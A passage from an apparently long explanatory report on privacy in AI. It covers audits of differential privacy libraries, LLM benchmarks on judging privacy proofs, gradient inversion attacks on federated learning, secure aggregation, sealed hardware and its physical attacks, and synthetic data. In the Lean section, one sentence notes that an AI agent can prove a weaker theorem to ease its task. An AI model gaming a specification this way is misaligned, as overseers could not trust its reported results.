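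### The 2026 audit of privacy libraries

Outside tests also give a developer little help in finding the faulty line. Cebere and colleagues therefore built a grey-box test, one that looks at some of a program's internal workings. It has three steps:

1. Run the program on one dataset. Each time it adds noise, record the number that went in, the noisy number that came out and the settings.
2. Run it on a neighbouring dataset, but replace each new noisy number with the recorded one.
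3. Compare the runs. Since the noisy numbers are the same, everything calculated from them should be too. If anything else differs, private data has leaked around the noise. If the numbers that went in differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the program adds too little noise.

In the paper's example, a program counts records, doubles the count and adds noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 1. For datasets of three and four records, the doubled counts are 6 and 8. They differ by 2, more than the assumed 1, so the test reports an error. An optional stage runs each source of noise many times to estimate its actual privacy loss.

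The researchers audited 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 violations. The table describes some of them.

| Library | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | It limited extreme values, then calculated with the original ones | One extreme record could overwhelm the noise |
| Diffprivlib | It used only a variable's lower limit to set the noise for a regression | Too little noise, possibly none |
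| Synthcity | Its formula for the noise could give zero | It could release exact values |
| dpmm | It took the range of possible values from the private data | One unusual record could change the range |
| Opacus | It used the exact number of training examples | It leaked the size of the dataset |

Opacus matters most for AI because developers use it to train models with DP-SGD. The leak is mainly a concern for small datasets, but a similar issue had gone unfixed for more than two years after it was reported. The audit found no violations in the tested parts of OpenDP, PipelineDP, TensorFlow Privacy, JAX Privacy and Google's differential privacy library.

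The total of 13 probably includes an error in SmartNoise SQL that overstated the privacy loss and so leaked nothing. But the researchers stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more.

None of this required AI. A developer still has to mark by hand which values must not depend on private data, and an LLM could perhaps help with that.

### How well LLMs judge privacy claims

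LLMs can read an algorithm in the English and mathematical notation its designers used, so nobody has to translate it into a special language. *DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well LLMs judge such descriptions, using 713 yes-or-no questions about whether an algorithm satisfies a stated guarantee.

The 588 textbook questions combine 49 functions with six standard ways of adding noise. Each combination appears once with the right amount of noise and once with too little. The other 125 questions come from research papers. The right answer to 83 of these is no, typically because the researchers changed a step, removed an assumption or claimed a stronger guarantee than the algorithm gives.

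In the table, precision is the share of a model's approvals that were right.

| Model | Textbook accuracy | Research F1 | Research precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | not tested | 0.83 | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 0.81 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | not tested | 0.79 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92% | 0.75 | 70% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 99.5% | 0.74 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 0.61 | 66% |
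| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84% | 0.60 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 0.60 | 64% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74% | 0.55 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 0.52 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 0.49 | 52% |
| Always answering yes | 50% | 0.50 | 34% |

GPT-5.5 answered 88% of the research questions correctly, but its scores imply that it approved about 9 of the 83 false claims. If nine in ten claims were true and its error rates stayed the same, about 99% of its approvals would be right. That would make it a useful first check, though the faults it missed would probably be subtle ones that people miss too.

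Most models made the clinic's mistake even on textbook questions. One standard method adds noise to several scores and reports which option came first. If the noise is Laplace, its scale must be twice the usual. Many models applied the usual scale and approved nearly everything, so they were right only about half the time. GPT-5 with high reasoning answered 99.8% of these questions correctly.

On the research questions, models often overlooked small changes to a problem's assumptions. Suppose a clinic divides its patients into groups and publishes a noisy count for each. If no patient is in two groups, each person affects only one count, and the total ε is the largest ε used for any one count. In one question, only consecutive groups were guaranteed not to overlap, so a patient could be in groups 1 and 3 and lose privacy twice. GPT-5.5 got this question wrong in all five attempts, and Gemini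 3.1 Pro was right once.

Models also filled in missing assumptions. In one question, an algorithm minimises a function to find the best-fitting solution, then adds noise to that solution. The amount of noise has to match how far one person's data can move the solution, but the question limited only how much that data can change the function. GPT-5.5 supplied the usual assumption and wrongly approved the algorithm in three of five attempts.

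One of the reported failures looks like an error in the benchmark. The algorithm adds up everyone's values except the last person's, and Wang and colleagues say that omitting that value doubles the sensitivity. But with three values, a, b and c, the sum is a + b. If the first person leaves, the sum becomes b, and if the last person leaves, it becomes a. Either way it changes by one person's value, as an ordinary sum would. The benchmark's answer is right only if the remaining people can change places when someone leaves, so the models marked wrong may have been right.

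The models did better with reference material. On the 18 hardest research questions, giving them the relevant theorem raised accuracy the most, and letting them retrieve passages from a collection of papers helped less. On the textbook method that announces a winner, one worked example raised accuracy from 57% to 74% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and from 51% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 grade the reasoning behind correct answers. It rated 98% of GPT-5.5's arguments as sound or nearly sound, compared with 85% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. GPT-5.4's grades may be biased towards a closely related model, so the gap is weak evidence that GPT-5.5's arguments are better.

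The scores probably understate what AI can do now. The models had no tools, so they couldn't run code or use a proof checker, and the tests don't include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

### Tools that LLMs wrote

LLMs have also written software that designs or repairs private algorithms. *Theory Under Construction* (Young and Bjørner, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system in which LLM agents spend a day or two writing research programs and auditing their own claims. Two of its 46 projects deal with differential privacy.

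The first, dp-mechanism-forge, looks for kinds of noise that give more accurate answers at the same ε. It proposes a candidate, and a verifier either accepts it or returns a counterexample that guides the next attempt. It also produces a certificate that a computer can check. Young and Bjørner report a median 3.66-fold gain in utility over Laplace noise, and a gain of about 80,000-fold at ε = 0.01.

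The larger figure may be weak evidence of usefulness. For a value that is either 0 or 1, Laplace noise at ε = 0.01 has an average squared error of 20,000. A program that ignores the data and always answers 0.5 has an error of 0.25, which is exactly 80,000 times smaller. That program is perfectly private, but its output contains no information about the data. A useless mechanism could therefore achieve the reported gain, though the gain may have another explanation.

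The second project, dp-verify-repair, checks an algorithm against six versions of differential privacy and looks for the smallest code change that would fix it. Young and Bjørner give no test results for the project.

In both projects, LLMs wrote the checker as well as the part that proposes designs or repairs, so an error in the checker could let a faulty algorithm through. Young and Bjørner did their most thorough testing on a different program, a bug finder for Python, and acknowledge that experts examined the rest to varying degrees.

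### Proofs written by AI and checked by Lean

An independent proof checker such as Lean would solve much of that problem. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), AI agents wrote Lean proofs of the main theorems of seven research papers, five of them from a leading theoretical computer science conference, and exposed a gap in one published proof. Privacy guarantees are also theorems, so the same approach should work for many of them. *EconCSLib* (2026), which applies the approach to economics, notes that people then have to check only the definitions and the statement of each theorem, because Lean checks the rest.

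The theorem statement still needs checking, since an agent can make its job easier by proving something weaker. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that prevents this by locking the statement and rejecting unapproved assumptions. But someone still has to decide whether the locked statement expresses the intended claim, because Lean cannot, as *AIProver* (2026) explains. For a privacy claim, that means checking that the theorem has the same ε the company advertises, that it protects a person if the company promises to protect people, and that it describes the numbers a real computer uses. A correct proof about ideal Laplace noise would not have stopped Mironov's attack on any of the four libraries.

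## Does federated learning keep personal data private?

Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal, but the developer normally collects the data first. With federated learning, devices instead train a shared model on their own data and send back only their changes to it. This keeps raw data out of a central database, but someone who sees the changes can sometimes reconstruct the data exactly. Secure aggregation and differential privacy noise greatly reduce that risk, and Google has used both in its phone keyboard. When a model is too big for a phone, sealed hardware in a data centre can process people's requests instead. That should keep out most employees and hackers, though perhaps not someone who can physically open the server.

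### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2017. Training repeats the same round many times:

1. The server chooses some of the available devices and sends them the current model.
2. Each device trains the model on its own data, usually for several steps.
3. The device works out how far each parameter has moved and sends these changes, called an update, to the server.
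4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to devices with more data, and adds the average to the model.

Suppose one parameter of a keyboard model is 2.0, and three phones hold 10, 30 and 60 sentences. Each phone trains the model on its own sentences, then sends the server the change in the parameter but not the sentences. If the changes are +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1, their average, weighted by the number of sentences on each phone, is (10 × 0.4 + 30 × 0.2 − 60 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.04, so the parameter becomes 2.04.

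In a simpler version, federated SGD, each device sends one gradient calculated from one batch of examples. Researchers who attack federated learning mostly assume this version because it is easier to break.

### How an update can give away a record

Imagine a hospital that trains a model to predict whether heart patients will be readmitted. The model multiplies a patient's age by 0.01 and the number of earlier admissions by 0.2, then adds a bias of 0.08. A result near 1 means readmission is likely. Training reduces half the squared error, so for one patient the gradients are

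weight gradient = error × input

bias gradient = error

Dividing the first by the second cancels the error and leaves the input. The table shows this for two invented patients, and for a batch containing both.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and earlier admissions | 72 and 3 | 50 and 1 | |
| Prediction | 1.40 | 0.78 | |
| Actual outcome | 1 (readmitted) | 0 (not readmitted) | |
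| Error | 0.40 | 0.78 | |
| Weight gradients | 28.8 and 1.2 | 39 and 0.78 | 33.9 and 0.99 |
| Bias gradient | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Weight gradients divided by bias gradient | 72 and 3 | 50 and 1 | 57.5 and 1.7 |

If the hospital sends patient A's gradients, the server recovers her exact age and number of admissions. It also has the model, so it can calculate the prediction of 1.40, subtract the error of 0.40 and determine that she was readmitted. Training for several steps on her record alone wouldn't protect her, because every step adds another multiple of the same input and the ratio stays the same.

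Mixing patients helps, because the values in the last column (age 57.5, 1.7 admissions) don't belong to any real patient. But a neural network has many neurons, and in a common design each one responds to only some of the inputs. If a neuron responds to only one record in the batch, its two gradients reveal that record, just as they revealed patient A's.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends this. Its attack recovers the records that some neuron has isolated, calculates their contribution to the gradient and subtracts it. Some of the remaining neurons then have only one unknown record left, so the attack can repeat the process. The table shows how much of a batch the attack recovered when the server followed the rules and only looked at what it received.

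| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS, movement data from phones | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The paper claims 94–100% recovery at batch sizes up to 128, but only two of its eight datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, reach that at both sizes. The test also used a small two-layer network with random starting weights, and each client sent a single gradient. Still, the recovered records were exact and correctly labeled. The attack finds unusual records first. In one batch of 256 images it recovered 61, most of which looked unlike the rest, so a patient with a rare condition might be more exposed than a typical one.

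### What an honest server can recover from larger models

Oualha distinguishes an honest-but-curious attacker, who follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from it, from a malicious one, who interferes with the system. An honest-but-curious server seems to learn little about clients' images from large modern models. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct images by starting from noise and adjusting it until it produced the same gradient as the client's image. They gave the attacker every advantage they could without letting it break the protocol, including the correct labels and batches of one image. Of the five modern ImageNet models they tested, only Swin-T allowed reconstructions with recognisable structure.

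This resistance is not very reassuring, though, because it can depend on small design details. In one older type of network, the attack failed when a normalisation step was moved from before a calculation to after it. Switching that step to fixed settings made the same network vulnerable again. Valadi and colleagues also left out attackers who already know what the client's images look like, and they say their conclusions may not apply to other kinds of data.

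Text looks more vulnerable because a language model's gradients carry traces of the words that produced them, so an attacker can test candidate words against them. *DAGER* (2024) used such tests to recover whole batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly. Later attacks handle longer texts and larger models. Li and Li's *SOMP* (2026) attacked models with up to eight billion parameters. It collects plausible words, builds sentences from them, and then chooses the few sentences whose gradients add up to the gradient the server received. In a batch of eight film reviews, it recovered "it's really, really bad" as "it's really bad". Li and Li report that it can still recover some meaningful text from batches of 128.

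These attacks work best on the gradient from a single training step, and less well when the phone trains for several steps before sending an update. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, found that reconstructed images remained poor under federated averaging even when the server knew every setting the client had used. Reconstructions were mostly worse with batches of one image than with batches of 16, probably because smaller batches mean more steps. However, *SPEAR++* (2025) reports an attack on certain networks that still works after federated averaging, so taking several local steps makes reconstruction harder but does not guarantee privacy.

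Uncertainty about these attacks has already affected a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. According to Valadi and colleagues, the country's privacy regulator concluded that the shared model weights might expose patients' information, and the project was not extended. The regulator has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that each project assesses its risks. The hospitals used tables of patient data, so Valadi and colleagues' reassuring results for photographs wouldn't have settled whether the weights exposed patients' information.

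### A dishonest server

A dishonest server can do much better, because it chooses the model it sends out. Guo and colleagues tested a 2022 attack called Robbing the Fed, which adds an extra layer to the front of the model. Each neuron in that layer responds to images brighter than its cutoff. Subtracting one neuron's gradients from its neighbour's leaves only the contribution of images whose brightness falls between the two cutoffs. If there is exactly one such image, the server can recover it by division. With 1,000 cutoffs and batches of 64, the server exactly recovered 60 or 61 of 64 images. That is about how many you would expect to land alone in a gap if 64 images fell at random into 1,000 equally likely gaps.

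Fine-tuning a language model this way isn't safe either. Phones and hospitals often use LoRA, a method that freezes the main model and trains only a small set of added parameters, so the server receives far fewer numbers. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) had the server tamper with both the main model and the added parameters so that each piece of the gradient isolated the token at one position. The server recovered single texts of 16 tokens perfectly or almost perfectly on three of the four models tested. In batches of 64 texts, it recovered 42–52% of the tokens. The risk to images is less certain. Guo and colleagues could reconstruct small images from LoRA training but not large ones. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reports much better reconstructions than earlier methods in batches of one or four, and smaller gains in batches of 16 or 32.

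The tampered model in *MineGrad* is useless for its supposed task, but the attack needs only one round, and phones usually train overnight when nobody is watching. Guo and colleagues consider this kind of attack impractical because clients can detect the changes. That is reasonable for a hospital with its own engineers, but a phone user has to rely on the app to check the model, and the company that runs the server usually also writes the app.

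### Secure aggregation and noise

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the best-known version in 2017. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. One phone adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel in the sum.

| Phone | True update | Shared secrets | What the server receives |
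|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +20 with B, +5 with C | 29 |
| B | 7 | −20 with A, +9 with C | −4 |
| C | 1 | −5 with A, −9 with B | −13 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The real protocol uses arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, which makes each masked update look completely random. If a phone drops out, the remaining phones help the server remove the leftover masks.

The sum resembles a gradient from one very large batch, which is much harder to invert, but an attacker may still be able to tell whether a particular record contributed. A dishonest server can also invent most of the phones in a round and subtract their known updates from the sum, leaving only the real phones' updates. Guo and colleagues describe attacks in which the server sends different models to different phones, so that the sum mainly reveals one target's update.

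Differential privacy (DP) noise limits what the sum of the phones' updates can still reveal about a person. The system caps the size of each phone's whole update and adds noise to the total, as DP-SGD does with single examples. The privacy unit is then the phone, so one guarantee can cover everything its owner typed.

Where the noise comes from affects both trust and accuracy. Users have to trust the server if it adds the noise. They don't if each phone adds enough to protect itself, but with 6,500 phones the total noise would then be about 81 times as large as necessary. With secure aggregation, each phone adds about 1/81 of the required noise, and the server sees only the sum, which contains the full amount. This works only if enough of the phones are honest and add their share.

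Too little noise may give almost no protection. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) reconstructed text from Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with four billion parameters, even after adding noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.001. They scored more than 70% on a measure of word overlap, while *DAGER* recovered almost nothing. They describe these as the first successful reconstructions in settings defended by differential privacy. But if a system clipped each update to length 1, noise that small would correspond to an ε of about 500,000, which is no protection in practice. The result does not weaken the formal guarantee at a sensible ε.

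### Gboard

Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented large deployment of federated learning. Google trains small language models on people's phones to suggest the next word, complete phrases and rank possible corrections. The phones take part when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, so Google can't select them at random, which DP-SGD's usual privacy accounting requires. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes the solution, an algorithm called DP-FTRL that adds noise to the running total of updates and doesn't need random selection for its privacy guarantee. Google also limits how often each phone can contribute.

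Google announced its first such model, for Spanish, in 2022, after training it for 2,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each. In a February 2024 blog post, Zheng Xu and Yanxiang Zhang of Google reported that more than 30 Gboard models had differential privacy guarantees with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. The table leaves out δ, which is tiny.

| Model | ε | Largest change in probability | Highest certainty for an attacker who began at 50% |
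|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest guarantee | 0.994 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| First Spanish model | 8.9 | 7,300 times | 99.99% |
| Weakest guarantee | 13.69 | 880,000 times | 99.9999% |

The strongest guarantee is very good. The weakest ensures little privacy by itself, although real leaks are probably far smaller than it allows. The privacy unit is much better than VaultGemma's because it covers everything a phone contributes to a model, not just one passage. However, it assumes that each user has one phone, and a phone that helps train several models has a larger total ε than it has for any one of them.

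These figures describe what someone could learn from the finished models, not what Google's own server could see. By 2023 Google had trained more than 20 models with differential privacy, but only two of them also used secure aggregation. For the others, users had to trust the server to average their updates and then delete them. Critics also object that federated learning lets companies exploit data they might otherwise have left alone, such as what people type in private.

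### LLM-generated text instead of phone training

Large language models now do part of this work. In 2024, Shanshan Wu and colleagues at Google used an LLM to produce text like what people type on phones, by rewriting public text and inventing conversations. A keyboard model first trained on this text predicted the next word 19–23% better, in relative terms, than one first trained on ordinary web text. Google still trained the model on users' phones afterwards, so the artificial text did not replace federated training.

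Charlie Hou and colleagues went further the same year with PrE-Text. A server generates many sample texts, and phones vote for those closest to their owners' writing. The server adds noise to the votes, generates variations of the winners, and then trains a model on this artificial text in the data centre. At ε = 1.29 and 7.58, small models trained this way did better than ones trained on the devices, with about a hundredth as much communication per round. PrE-Text can also improve models too large to fit on phones, since the training happens in the data centre. But these were research experiments, and federated learning may keep an advantage when people's typing differs from anything the LLM can imitate.

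### Sealed hardware

Artificial text can help train a large model, but people who use the model still have to send it their questions and documents. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Zhang, Ramage and colleagues expected trusted execution environments to play a larger role as generative AI grew. Such an environment encrypts its part of the computer's memory and blocks access even by the operating system and the machine's administrators, so data are readable only inside the processor.

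A user can't see inside a distant data centre, so the hardware has to prove what it is running. This process is called attestation:

1. As the machine starts up, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
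4. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only that machine can read it.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. An approved program that copies every request into a log would still pass, so outsiders need to be able to inspect the software itself.

Apple built Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, around this requirement. The system uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records the fingerprint of every production software release in a public log that it can add to but not alter without detection. An iPhone will not send data to a server whose software isn't in the log. Apple also publishes the software itself, lets researchers run it on a Mac, and offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. The servers are meant to delete each request after answering it, and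 administrators cannot log in to them remotely. An outside company relays requests to hide the user's internet address, which makes it harder to steer one person's data to a compromised server.

Researchers can check a great deal about the software, but they can't inspect the chips in Apple's data centres in the same way. Apple also makes the chips, issues the certificates and runs the service. The company says it photographs and checks server components before use, and that an independent observer monitors part of the process.

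Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models for features such as summaries of phone recordings, using Google's own AI chips, AMD processors that have a trusted execution environment, and outside relays. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design before launch. Its findings included a timing flaw in the relays that might allow users to be identified under some conditions, a risk Google considered low. NCC concluded that the system protected data well against outsiders and rogue insiders, but not if Google as an organisation decided to break it. This is much less protection than users might expect from the word "private".

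Gboard has adopted the same approach for some tasks. In 2025 Google described a system that finds new words people type. Phones upload encrypted data, and only attested software that adds DP noise can decrypt it. The raw data leave the phone, so the system gives up the central feature of federated learning, but outsiders can check which program processes the data. This may be a better trade-off for users who worry about what the server does.

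### Physical attacks

In October 2025, three groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could cheaply break widely used trusted execution environments. All three groups put a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | What the board does | Reported cost | Technology affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Redirects memory requests, so that attackers can replay or read protected data | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory |
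| WireTap | Records encrypted memory traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Records encrypted memory traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the processor's memory encryption, which saves time by always encrypting the same value at the same address in the same way. An attacker who records the memory traffic can tell when a value repeats, and can gradually work out the secret signing key by watching the traffic while the chip signs something.

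An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an ordinary computer pass for a sealed one. The TEE.fail attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, so a customer could send confidential prompts to a machine with no protection. A key from a server the attacker bought could work as well as one from the victim's data centre, unless the service accepts only machines it has registered itself.

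Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand attackers with physical access. But a data centre's operator has physical access, and protecting data from the operator is a main reason for using a trusted execution environment. In practice, the risk depends on who runs the data centre. A small cloud firm could tamper with a server unnoticed more easily than one employee could in a closely guarded Google data centre.

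None of the three groups attacked Private Cloud Compute or Private AI Compute. Apple's chips have their memory in the same package as the processor, so an attacker couldn't simply slip a board between them. Google's system uses AMD processors, but it relies on Google's physical security and its own checks as well as on the chip.

Secure aggregation, attestation and encrypted requests also depend on cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that AI models they were testing had led them to weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so the public can't yet tell whether any of these systems use them.

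## Can AI-generated data and summaries replace personal records?

Federated learning and sealed hardware limit who sees personal records, but a computer somewhere still has to process them. An organisation can also withhold the records and release an AI-written summary or artificial records that resemble the real ones. Both are useful for answering questions about large groups. Neither is anonymous just because a model produced it, and the versions with a mathematical privacy guarantee lose rare cases and many precise facts.

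### Where artificial records come from

Suppose a clinic has a table of its patients' ages, villages and diagnoses. A model trained on this table learns how often each value occurs and which values go together, for example that diabetes is more common after 60. It can then generate new rows with the same patterns. An artificial 67-year-old with diabetes need not match any real patient, because the model learned from hundreds of similar patients. But if only one patient is 34, lives in a small village and has a rare blood disease, her record is the only example of that combination in the training data. The model may leave the combination out, or it may produce a row nearly identical to hers.

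In their survey *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) call the belief that synthetic data are inherently private "a common and dangerous misconception". The belief holds only for data made without any real records, as when someone asks an LLM to invent a complaint to a bank. Such complaints reveal nothing about the bank's own customers, but they may not resemble real complaints, and this is hard to check without real ones for comparison.

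### Why similarity scores miss the risk

Companies that sell synthetic data often test it by measuring the distance from each artificial record to the closest real one. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes a careful version, in which distance is the number of columns that differ. The tester trains the model on half of the real records and sets the other half aside. If about half of the artificial records are closer to a training record than to any record set aside, the model doesn't seem to have copied its training data.

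An average like this can hide the people most at risk. Suppose 10 of 1,000 artificial records nearly copy patients with rare diseases, and the other 990 are equally likely to be closer to either half. The expected share is 50.5%, which looks like a pass.

*The DCR Delusion* (2025) compared distance scores with membership inference attacks on three well-known generators and found that the scores were a poor guide to the risk. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) gives examples of data that passed every similarity test and still exposed people, and notes that some companies rely on these tests alone. The scores can also raise false alarms. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that an artificial record may be close to a real one simply because many people are alike.

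Similarity-based privacy scores can leak information because software computes them from the real records. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, an attack that requested only a few scores worked perfectly. Deleting exact copies of real records from the artificial data doesn't help, because in a large enough artificial dataset, a plausible combination of values that never appears probably belonged to a real person.

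### Testing synthetic text

Membership inference tests each record separately. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) sets out the procedure for text:

1. The tester writes a distinctive record, called a canary, and tosses a coin. On heads, the canary goes into the private data, possibly several times.
2. The tester fine-tunes a model on the data and has it generate artificial text.
3. An attacker who sees only the artificial text guesses how the coin landed.

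Repeating the test many times shows how often the attacker beats chance. But each repetition requires training a new model, which takes a lot of computing. This is one reason companies prefer distance scores.

*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) attacked text from generators with differential privacy guarantees. On a set of clinical notes, its attack found a modest leak from one generator at ε = 4, scoring 0.66, while the better of two earlier attacks scored 0.57. These scores appear to use the standard scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

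On another dataset, the new attack's scores stayed between 0.60 and 0.65 as ε fell from 4 to 0.5. A guarantee of ε = 0.5 should cap the score at about 0.62. The highest score at that setting, 0.647, exceeded the cap, probably because of chance or because the researchers reported the best of several attacks.

### Two ways to add a guarantee

A developer can train the generator with DP-SGD, as Google did with VaultGemma, so that the differential privacy guarantee covers all the text it generates. Ponomareva and colleagues judge that this method produces the best synthetic text when the developer has enough private data and computing power.

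The alternative, Private Evolution, leaves the model as it is. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced it for images, on the reasoning that a large public model can already produce something close to the private data and only needs steering. *Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) adapted it to tables. It works in rounds:

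1. The public model generates a batch of candidates from a general description.
2. Each private record votes for the candidate closest to it.
3. Software adds noise to the vote counts and keeps the candidates with the most votes.
4. The model generates variations on those, which become the candidates for the next round.

Suppose a clinic has 200 letters from patients and wants a total ε of 1 over five rounds, so each round gets 0.2. Each letter has one vote. The Laplace noise therefore has an average size of 1/0.2, or 5 votes. One round might look like this:

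| Candidate letter about | True votes | Noise | Noisy votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness after night shifts | 90 | +4 | 94 | Kept |
| Migraine | 70 | −7 | 63 | Kept |
| Back pain | 37 | +2 | 39 | Dropped |
| A rare blood disease | 3 | +6 | 9 | Dropped |

If Ana wrote one of the three letters about the blood disease, removing it would change the last count from 3 to 2, a difference too small to notice behind the noise. The public model never receives her letter, only information about which candidates won. But the disease also disappears from the artificial letters, so they are useless to anyone studying it.

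Private Evolution needs no access to the model's parameters, so it works with commercial models. According to *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025), Microsoft and Apple have adopted it, but it does far worse than training a model on the private data when those data are very unlike the public model's training data. A hospital whose records use unusual abbreviations might have that problem. Both methods also need many documents, as Krčo and colleagues note, so they can't replace anonymisation for someone who wants to share a single letter.

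### What the guarantee costs

Artificial text with a DP guarantee can capture the style of a collection fairly well. *EPSVec* (2026) describes a method that steers an existing model with noisy vectors computed from the private data, and uses a score called MAUVE to measure how closely the artificial text resembles the real text. The score was 19.2 when the model had no private data, 48.2 with the private method at ε = 3, and 61.3 with two real examples in the prompt and no privacy protection. The private method therefore achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that the unprotected examples did.

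Artificial text preserves facts much less well. *ContinuousBench* (2026) trained models on artificial text and tested them on facts from the original collection. The table shows the share of a four-billion-parameter model's answers that an LLM judged correct.

| Facts tested | Artificial text without DP | ε = 100 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,415 | 39.9% | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| The 266 repeated at least 400 times | 79.7% | 34.2% | 24.4% |

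Even at ε = 100, which guarantees almost no privacy, the number of correct answers fell by two-thirds. Ramesh and colleagues found a similar loss when they fine-tuned a model with differential privacy directly. A company could probably use this kind of synthetic text to teach a support chatbot how customers phrase their complaints, but not the details of the company's products.

Some results are inflated because the public model's training data included the supposedly private test data. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) avoids this by using reviews of scientific papers that came out after all the models it tested. At ε = 1, it reports that 2,000 artificial reviews were nearly as useful for training as the real ones, which scored 34.6%. That is encouraging for a task that depends on general patterns.

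### Turning ε into a risk

A hospital's lawyers will want to know the chance that someone identifies a patient, which ε doesn't measure directly. The standard conversion takes an attacker's chance of guessing right without the data and multiplies it by e^ε to get an upper limit. Suppose Ana is equally likely to live in any of 1,000 villages, so a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time. At ε = 1, data that include her record can raise that to at most 0.27%. At ε = 10, the formula gives a number far above 100%, so it sets no limit.

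For bell-curve noise, this is much too pessimistic. A single ε has to cover the worst case, which such noise hardly ever reaches. A newer approach, f-differential privacy, uses the whole curve of possible outcomes. For one release with bell-curve noise, the attacker's chance is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + μ)

Here p is the chance that a blind guess is right, and μ is the most that one person can shift the result, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The table applies both methods to Ana's village, with δ = 0.00001.

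| ε | μ | Standard conversion | f-differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 4.4 | 1 | 8% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 2 | no limit | 14% |

Both columns use the same noise and differ only in the calculation. Bogdan Kulynych and Jean Louis Raisaro of Lausanne University Hospital described a larger gap in a June 2026 interview with SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data. In one setting, the standard conversion gave a risk of 99%, while their method proved that no attacker could exceed 26%. Google's first Spanish keyboard model therefore probably protects people better than its ε of 8.9 suggests. Kulynych and Raisaro also said that even ε = 100 often limits attacks well in practical tests, though a better attack could change that.

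### How Clio reads conversations

AI companies want to know what people do with chatbots, but the conversations are full of illnesses, debts and trade secrets. Anthropic built a system called Clio so that a model could read them instead of its staff. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the main steps:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Anthropic calls the answers facets.
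2. Software groups answers with similar meanings into clusters.
3. Software drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit private details.
5. Another model call grades each description for privacy, and Clio removes those that fail.

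In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write search-engine spam.

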